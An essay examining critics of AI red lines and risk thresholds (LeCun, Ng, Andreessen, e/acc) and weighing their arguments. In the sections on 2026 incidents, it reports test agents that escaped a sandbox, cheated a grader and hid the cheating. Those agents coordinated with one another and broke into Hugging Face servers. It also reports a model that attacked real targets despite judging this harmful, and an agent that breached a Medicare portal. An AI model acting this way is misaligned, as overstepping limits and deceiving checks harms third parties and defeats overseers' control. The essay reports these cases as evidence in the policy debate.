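# Accelerationist and open-source critics of AI red lines and risk thresholds

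## Red lines, risk thresholds and the critics who reject both

Governments, AI companies and campaigners have proposed two kinds of limit on advanced artificial intelligence. A red line is a prohibition on building or using a kind of AI, whatever its benefits. A threshold is a level of tested ability or computing power at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply to a model. Most of the argument is about where to set these limits, but a smaller group of critics, with a good deal of money and scientific standing, would rather have none. The best known are the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen and his firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 that wants to speed up technological progress, above all in AI.

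The critics mainly argue that the dangers are too speculative to justify delay, that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the models themselves, and that restrictions would hand control of the technology to a few companies and governments. Their underlying beliefs differ so much that evidence supporting one critic's argument can weaken another's.

### Bans and thresholds

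In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, two nonprofit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including fifteen winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers offer examples without endorsing a particular list. Some are limits on use, such as forbidding AI systems to hold nuclear launch authority, run a social scoring scheme or pass themselves off as human. Others would stop developers from building certain systems, such as one that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or one that its operators cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it. Someone who wants the law to punish harmful uses could accept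 most of the limits on use. The dispute is mainly over the limits on building, which bind developers before anyone has been harmed.

A capability threshold differs from a red line in that a developer may cross it and carry on, provided it takes on further obligations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes rules for its own conduct in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 it revised the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier wording covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the new test as whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but replacing a top specialist sounds harder than assisting a team, and a company that writes its own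 threshold can also change it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic commits to keep at least a fixed set of protections in place, whatever its competitors do: classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, and security controls. The hard part is knowing when a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming steadily harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

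Nobody has to make that judgement to apply a compute threshold, which is a quantity of training computation. The European Union's AI Act contains the main current example, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" falls into a class that carries systemic risk, and regulators presume that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb relates the computation C to the number of parameters N, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens D, the word fragments in its training text:

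$$C \approx 6ND$$

Under this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The model is not banned, but its developer must meet testing and reporting requirements. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the class, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. This need for amendment is a weakness of compute thresholds. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

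Bans and thresholds overlap in practice, so critics have reason to treat them as one target. The Global Call's organisers cite company policies as early versions of red lines. They quote OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a model above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is a threshold with a conditional ban attached.

### What "open" means

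The second group of terms describes how developers release models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Open source in the strict sense also requires the code and information about the training data, so that outsiders can study how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it. People often say "open source" when only the weights are available.

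The distinction between open and closed weights explains much of the hostility to thresholds. The safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its weapons thresholds include filtering requests as they arrive, vetting users and restricting which employees can access the weights. These all depend on the developer keeping the model on machines it controls. Once a developer has published the weights, users can run the model without the filters, and nobody can recall the copies. For a company that publishes its weights, a rule requiring such safeguards comes close to a ban on publishing any model above the threshold, which is why the 2026 dispute over open-weight models is so heated. Not all open developers side with the critics. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, signed the Global Call.

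### The critics and their interests

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom signed the Global Call. He was chief AI scientist at Meta from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's biographical page *Yann LeCun*, and is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. His interests changed when he left Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models. At AMI he is selling an alternative to the language models that most threshold proposals have in view, and a founder who tells investors that language models are a dead end also has a commercial reason to call them harmless.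 But he said both things for years before AMI existed, which is evidence against reading the view as a sales pitch.

Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online course company Coursera, and he has taught machine learning to a very large audience. He also runs AI Fund, which builds and backs start-ups that make AI applications. These start-ups need cheap models to build on, so Ng has a financial motive to oppose rules that would make models more expensive or scarcer. But his financial interests do not all support his position, because he proposes regulating applications instead of the underlying technology, and his companies make applications.

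Andreessen's interests are larger and easier to trace. He co-created the Mosaic web browser, co-founded Netscape, and runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. His biography on the firm's site, *Marc Andreessen*, says he sits on the boards of eleven portfolio companies and of Meta. He was already a Meta director when he wrote his best-known defences of AI in 2023, and shareholders re-elected him on 27 May 2026 to serve until the next annual meeting, according to the filing reproduced in Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A month later the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named him to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders. In *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, Stanciuc (2026) described the appointment as legal but noted that Andreessen's firm has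 billions invested in areas related to the decisions he will now advise on.

Two AI deals are worth over $8 billion to Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. SpaceX bought one of the firm's holdings, the coding tool Cursor, and Stripe agreed to buy another, the model marketplace OpenRouter. The firm has also spent heavily on politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a political committee set up to discourage AI regulation started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting a quarter with no new donations, while committees that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Brockman's involvement is hard to reconcile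 with the claim that the leading laboratories want regulation in order to shut out rivals.

In August 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the US Justice Department was investigating whether partners at Andreessen Horowitz improperly sit on the boards of competing AI companies. Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran; both companies sell software for handling large volumes of data. The department had reached no decision and could drop the case. A firm that warns of concentrated power in AI should expect questions about the antitrust inquiry, though it has no bearing on whether red lines are wise.

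The e/acc founders began under pseudonyms. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. Forbes revealed his identity in 2023. Studio Dirt noted that he was by then the most recognisable figure in a movement that calls itself leaderless. His co-author "bayeslord" writes under a pseudonym, so readers cannot check for a financial interest. The founders opposed the people who propose red lines from the beginning. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the group had bonded over mocking AI safety advocates and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its money and careers, and is a large source of support for AI safety work). He called such people part of a "hallmonitor complex".

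### Who the critics are not

Doubt about AI catastrophe does not by itself lead to support for light regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, like LeCun, has little patience with predictions that machines will wipe out humanity, but unlike him she wants much stricter rules for AI companies now, on matters such as discrimination and surveillance. When Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, she replied that its promoters were "absolutely bonkers", an exchange recorded in RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024).

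Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, also attacks the firm over present harm. The article introduces a survey by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, of 18 of the firm's investments, and lists companion apps linked to suicide and a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. The Midas Project also signed the Global Call, so an organisation can both be concerned about present harm and support red lines.

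Another group prefers thresholds to bans. Its members accept that a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, could become gravely dangerous, but they want development to continue under conditions. This group overlaps with supporters of bans. Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the Global Call while working for companies that use thresholds.

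### The accelerationist creed

Among the critics, only the e/acc founders offer a whole philosophy. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) present it as a chain of short points that starts with physics. They write that life arose through "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They derive this from results in statistical physics by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case, since things that replicate consume more. In their account, intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, companies and states are larger organisms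 made of many minds, and capitalism is the intelligence that moves resources among them.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real equation. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a process and the probability of the same process run backwards stand in the ratio

$$\frac{P_{\text{forward}}}{P_{\text{reverse}}} = e^{Q/k_B T}$$

where Q is the heat released and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run in reverse. This explains why a log burns to ash and the ash never turns back into a log. But the equation compares a process with its own reversal, and the creed needs a comparison between different futures, which also depends on other things, such as how easily a system can reach each state. The step from heat to civilisations is a conjecture.

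Verdon and bayeslord also borrow from genetics, and this argument bears more directly on regulation. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Verdon and bayeslord infer that a society adapts fastest when it permits the most variation, and that control from above suppresses variation. They add that regulators have incomplete information and rely on crude models of a chaotic system. This last point is the best in the post, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. The appeal to Fisher is weaker, because fitness in his theorem means reproductive success, which need not track anyone's welfare. Selection also requires survivors, and if the worst fears behind red lines are right, a single failed experiment could wipe out the whole population.

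The founders conclude from this tendency that people have a duty to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of intelligence, through free markets and through work on non-biological minds. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The founders believe intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars, which offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that AI will displace human beings.

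The standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that a fact about what tends to happen does not establish what anyone ought to do. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor then spends the appointment explaining nitrogen. The science may all be correct, but it gives the patient no reason to skip treatment.

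Defenders of e/acc usually answer that resisting the universe is pointless, because whoever tries will lose. But if the outcome is certain, nobody needs a movement to hasten it, and if people can delay or redirect it, they still have to decide whether they should. Even a certain long-run trend would leave open how fast it happens and whether humans survive it. The founders have a better answer, which is that a universe with more intelligence and consciousness is a better one, and that a civilisation that tries to stand still will decay. This combines an ethical premise with a prediction, both of which can be disputed, and it no longer needs the argument from thermodynamics. It does need the new minds to be conscious, which Verdon and bayeslord support only by asserting that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition.

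### How powerful will AI be?

LeCun, Ng and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, but they disagree on the most basic question. LeCun holds that present systems are too limited to threaten humanity. His company, AMI, is founded on that view. Fortune (2025) described its aim as building "world models" that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions, whereas today's language models predict the next word. LeCun has promised that the new systems will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable", in remarks carried by Singapore EDB, the city-state's economic development agency, but so far they exist only as prototypes. Ng is closer to LeCun than to the accelerationists, and often compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose tool.

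In his 2023 Techno-Optimist Manifesto, Andreessen wrote that humanity is poised for an "intelligence takeoff", and he welcomed it. Verdon and bayeslord also welcome it, whether or not humans end up in charge.

LeCun's and Andreessen's positions cannot simply be combined. If LeCun is right that dangerous ability is far off, a capability threshold set at a dangerous level would require little of developers beyond testing, since no model would reach it for years. He would then have to object on other grounds, such as badly drawn tests, or compute thresholds that catch large but harmless models. Progress in AI could also disprove his premise, and Anthropic's growing trouble in ruling out automated AI research is some evidence against it. Such progress is compatible with Andreessen's optimism and even strengthens his case, because the more AI can do, the more people lose by delaying it. But if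 a takeoff is coming, he cannot argue, as LeCun does, that AI is too weak to do harm, and he needs a separate reason to think that very powerful systems will be safe.

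## Are the dangers too speculative to justify delay?

LeCun, Ng and Andreessen all dismiss the gravest fears about AI as speculative, but "speculative" can mean several things. It can mean that nobody has described a believable mechanism by which AI could cause a catastrophe, that nobody has ever observed such a catastrophe, or that nobody can put a reliable probability on it. A danger can be speculative in one of these senses but not another. For example, nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has never happened, but physicists understand the mechanism in detail.

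LeCun mostly disputes the mechanism by which AI would cause harm, and he also relies on the lack of any observed case. Ng raises both objections and also gives a probability of harm. Andreessen argues from what would be lost by waiting, but his argument depends on the probability of harm more than he admits.

### The jet engine

In a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, LeCun compared regulating AI for existential risk to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He said that no existing system could learn as well as a cat, and that language models could not plan or really reason. His comparison reflects the reasonable idea that people find out how a machine fails by building it, so rules written beforehand will probably guard against the wrong failures.

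Aviation history partly supports this. A rulebook for jets written in the 1930s would probably have missed the metal fatigue that broke up two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, over the Mediterranean in 1954. But airlines could learn from those crashes because each killed only the people on board, and others could study the wreckage. Supporters of red lines fear an AI failure that nobody would be left to study. LeCun's comparison depends on AI failures being small enough to learn from, which is the point the two sides dispute.

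LeCun has since changed the comparison. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In 2023 he thought it was too early for rules, but his reassurance now depends on standards. He may have voluntary standards in mind, but jets would then be an odd example, because aircraft standards are compulsory and regulators apply them before an airliner carries passengers.

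He also told the Seoul audience that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He added that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. That exception is large, because hacking is a software skill and a system can do it well without understanding the physical world as a cat does.

LeCun argued in 2023 that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, or Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. The usual case for worry doesn't depend on such a desire. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and access and nobody can switch it off, so it may seek these things as means. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told US senators that people should expect to lose control of the future to very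 capable general AI. Ng testified to the same forum that he could see no "plausible path" from AI to human extinction. At the time, neither had many examples of real systems misbehaving to cite.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model kept inside the company. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in a sandbox meant to have no way out to the internet, but the agents got out. In its technical report, OpenAI described what they did as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

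*Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, reports that around 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator-level access to several clusters of its servers. Most of these agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They carried on to learn how the grader worked and to hide the cheating from a check that the grader didn't perform.

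LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the year's rogue agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

He is right about the sandboxes, and a well-run company could have stopped the break-in. OpenAI said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged it more than a day ahead, but the company had not used them on these tests. It also had weeks of notice. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others.

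The rest of LeCun's reply is weaker. OpenAI asked the agents to solve a test, not to break into another company. According to The Batch, the agents recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical but went ahead anyway. LeCun could answer that the developers had rewarded the wrong thing, and OpenAI does partly blame training that reinforced cheating. But that answer undercuts his broader claim that people design AI and can therefore make it safe, because engineers choose the training process but often discover only afterwards what behaviour it has produced.

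Calling such failures "preventable" does not settle whether to regulate. If leading laboratories build insecure sandboxes and, as LeCun also told Forlini, many of them lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, that is a stronger reason to require better containment than to impose a ban. As would be expected from Ng, The Batch concluded that the remedy is better engineering and safety practice rather than a pause.

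The break-in is mainly evidence of how a catastrophe could happen. The agents took over other people's machines because access looked useful for a test score, even though nobody had given them a desire to dominate. This is a small, real example of the behaviour that LeCun's remark about Einstein implied was unlikely. It still falls far short of an AI takeover. The agents had a narrow goal, human investigators reconstructed what had happened, and nothing suggests that the agents could have kept control against determined opposition.

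### Knowing and doing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, was responsible for nearly all of the unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

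AISI's researchers rebuilt the situation in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken it for an exercise, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

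This matters for LeCun's claim in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Mythos 5 did the wrong thing after giving the right answer, so a developer who checks only what a model says about harm could approve a model that goes on to cause harm.

The study is still a poor guide to how often such conduct would occur in normal use, because the models had instructions to hack something and lacked the filters the public versions have. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely unless someone tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated replay, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, which partly supports LeCun's view that engineers can fix these faults. Anthropic still called the remaining rates concerning.

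### How capable are the models?

Bad conduct would matter less if the systems were weak, as LeCun says they are. The best public review of hacking ability is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which pooled about fifteen benchmarks for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Most of them measure exploitation, which is turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

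The gain in finding new flaws, a separate skill, was harder to establish. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but they had also begun spending far more on the search. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Ng had told the Senate forum that making flaws easier to find favors defenders, who can patch them. The review only partly supports him. Discovery helps defenders, but the clearest jump was in exploitation, which leaves them less time to apply a patch. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such a model would force people to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. That would be serious and expensive, though far short of extinction. The review also matters for the argument about mechanism, because it is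 no longer safe to assume that an AI that escaped its controls would be too clumsy to achieve anything.

The evidence on biology favours the critics. Ng compared asking a chatbot for help with a bioweapon to asking one how to win an Olympic medal, because the advice may be sound but the medal remains very hard to win. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful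 resource.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but they may have helped a little. The trial does not show what a trained team could do with late-2026 models, and trained teams are closer to what Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover.

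### One in ten million

None of these studies yields a probability of extinction. Ng, to his credit, wrote one down. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, objected that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that he could no more refute them than prove that radio signals from Earth will not bring hostile aliens. He was partly answering the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories had ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He proposed breaking the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities over the next hundred years:

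$$P = \underbrace{0.001}_{\text{AI goes rogue}} \times \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{nobody stops it}} \times \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{it is able to kill everyone}} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

At that rate, this particular extinction would be about a billion years away. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that it contained "debatable assumptions". He wanted the government to fund agencies to do such calculations properly. People have tended to omit these caveats in public debate. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, repeated the figure without them when reporting that Ng now finds such warnings "much more science fiction than science".

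Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI system capable of killing everyone would probably also be good at avoiding detection, so if the third step is possible at all, the second is more likely than it looks on its own. The product also covers only one route to disaster, and the total risk is the sum over all routes. If each of Ng's guesses is ten times too low, the risk is a thousand times larger, or 1 in 10,000.

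The incidents of 2026 bear on Ng's inputs. He justified the figure of 1 in 1,000 partly by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. That was apparently true of Mythos 5, yet it often attacked anyway, so his reason for the low number has lost most of its force. The nine runs in 43 still shouldn't replace his figure, because tampering with a software project is very different from choosing a goal that requires human extinction. His second step assumes that other AI systems would probably spot a rogue and help to stop it. At Hugging Face the agents mostly cooperated with each other, although they were copies of two models in one experiment and no one had assigned them to watch each other.

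Ng also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's tendency to overestimate the probability of vivid, unlikely disasters. That is a fair warning about surveys of expert opinion, but it doesn't establish the correct probability, and Ng's own inputs are one expert's opinions. Nobody has a reliable estimate, but that doesn't mean the probability is small. The fact that nobody has observed human extinction is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since nobody would be left to report it.

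### "A form of murder"

Governments have to decide whether to delay AI while its dangers are uncertain. Andreessen (2023) opposes delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* because he thinks AI can save lives, by preventing deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He infers that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and concludes that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder".

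The premise is plausible, and Ng agrees with it. He told the senators that any count of AI's dangers must include the dangers it reduces. But the premise is also a forecast, and a critic who rejects predictions of harm as speculative should be equally careful with predictions of cures.

Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" of AI will cost lives is much too broad, because it holds only for a slowdown that reaches life-saving uses. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would not hold up a program that reads X-rays or a car that brakes by itself. The claim is stronger for general-purpose frontier models, which increasingly help with medical research. A rule that delays them would delay some of that work, though how much depends on the rule.

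Calling delay "murder" is inflammatory and adds little to the argument. Murder requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI down are trying to prevent deaths. If failing to create a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who backed a video game instead of a drug company would also be guilty. The claim is right that deaths caused by delay count as much as deaths caused by haste, but the same reasoning applies to the victims of an AI catastrophe, whose deaths would also have been preventable.

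Andreessen then attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that an activity which might do grave harm may be restricted before the harm is proved. He calls it "deeply immoral" and writes that it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first harnessed fire. His main example is nuclear power, which he says the principle was invented to stop. That history is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, particularly on air pollution. The example still shows that caution can cause deaths that are easy to overlook, because countries that held back from nuclear power burned more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year.

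The objection that the precautionary principle would have forbidden fire defeats a strict version of the principle, under which nobody may do anything until they have proved it safe. No one could satisfy that rule, and it would forbid many precautions as well. The milder version would have allowed fire, because it permits governments to restrict something before it is proved harmful but doesn't require them to. It leaves them to weigh the harms of a restriction against the harms of going without one.

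### Weighing a year's delay

A rough calculation, with figures chosen purely for illustration, shows what the weighing involves. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, and that a restriction postpones this benefit by one year. The delay costs 600,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, it breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

$$\Delta p = \frac{0.01 \times 60{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000075$$

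which is 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000.

On Ng's estimate the delay is a terrible bargain. One in 10 million of 8 billion people is 800 expected lives, so even a delay that removed the entire risk would cost 750 times as many lives as it saved. Other estimates reverse the result:

| Probability of extinction without the delay | Expected deaths | Share of the risk the delay must remove to break even |
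|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Ng) | 800 | Impossible |
| 1 in 10,000 (each of Ng's guesses raised tenfold) | 800,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 0.75% |

Andreessen could reply that 1% is far too low for a technology he calls a universal problem solver. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and it would have to cut the risk by 0.375 percentage points to be justified. A narrow rule that delayed only a tenth of the original 1% benefit would need to cut the risk by 0.00075 points. These calculations include only people now alive, and anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

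Whether delay is justified therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much delay would lower that likelihood. Supporters of delay often argue that the risk is serious but assume that delay would reduce it. A year's delay helps only if developers use it to make their systems safer, and it could do harm if less careful rivals used it to catch up. Developers may not use the time well. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the Hugging Face break-in and a monitor that could have caught it, but it did not act on the warning or use the monitor.

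## Regulating harmful uses instead of models

Ng and Andreessen Horowitz want the law to punish people who use AI to do harm, while leaving developers free to build and release models. This approach, called use-based regulation, is attractive partly because lawmakers can adopt it without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

### Motors, hammers and email

Ng distinguishes a technology, a tool with many possible uses, from an application, which uses the tool to serve particular customers. His example in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) is the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and blenders and dialysis machines would disappear along with the bombs. He would have regulators examine applications one by one and accepts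 that they might ban some classes outright, such as certain munitions.

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar case. When someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not specially regulate making hammers. American lawmakers also did not regulate the internet's underlying protocols, such as TCP/IP for moving data and SMTP for email, but held people responsible for how they used them.

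The argument has four premises: a general-purpose model is only as risky as the way it is used, its developer cannot foresee or prevent every misuse, existing law already applies to people who misuse it, and duties on developers burden small firms most.

Ng is right that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by looking at its motor, but governments do control some general-purpose materials before anyone misuses them. The European Union restricts public sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and bombers use as an explosive. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station, but no country sells it freely, even though bombing cities is already illegal. These materials differ from motors in how much damage their worst use would do and how little extra work that use would take. A motor is a minor part of a guided bomb, while a model that could take a small team through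 making a nerve agent would be much closer to the uranium.

The gap between technology and application is also narrower for AI than for motors. An engineer has to design a blender around a motor, whereas a model with internet access can become an application when somebody types a sentence. Perault's email example is also only partly encouraging. SMTP was designed without a way to check who had sent a message, and forged senders have been a problem ever since. Light rules probably helped the internet grow, but some of the early design choices harmed users.

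### What developers and courts can prevent

Ng says it is practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody will misuse a model. He points to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and to fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove the safeguards from an open model. He is right, and a law that demanded a guarantee would be a bad one, but laws rarely do. A carmaker is not liable for every crash, but it must test the brakes and is liable if it sells cars with brakes it should have known were faulty. A developer can likewise test before release whether a model helps with weapons or attacks computers without permission, even though the tests will miss things.

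a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* takes up a version of this objection. Lawyers often want to place liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and the firm grants that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design. It replies that developers under this threat would overreact, refusing whole categories of question and making their products much less useful. It prefers a rebuttable presumption that the user is liable for outputs the user prompted. A court could set the presumption aside where the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had intentionally designed the product to do wrong.

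Overcautious models are a real problem, but that is a reason to ask developers for reasonable care rather than perfection. Most accidents come from ordinary carelessness, not deliberate wrongdoing, and the firm's one example of developer fault does not cover carelessness.

Existing law works best against harms like fraud, where a court can identify the culprit and make the victim whole. The economist Steven Shavell set out its limits in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, which is often true of AI. It deters badly when the wrongdoer may escape a lawsuit or cannot pay. Suppose a company with assets W can take a precaution that lowers the probability of a harm L by Δp. The company's saving and society's saving are

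$$\Delta p \times \min(L, W) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta p \times L$$

A company with $10 million that could cause $500 million in harm gains only 2% of the value of its own precaution. Compulsory insurance could close some of that gap for moderate harms. No payment would be adequate for a disaster that killed millions, and a prison sentence will not deter a terrorist who expects to die. In its liability guide, Andreessen Horowitz asks lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a cut-off date for claims, which would weaken deterrence further. Such limits may suit a system that also has safety rules, but the firm opposes most such rules.

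### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had been given the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

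Use-based regulation needs a user at fault, and the Medicare attack has no obvious one. Whoever set the task had asked for nothing illegal. The agent broke in without being told to, but it cannot hold intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge, which Hattie thinks will be very difficult when the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

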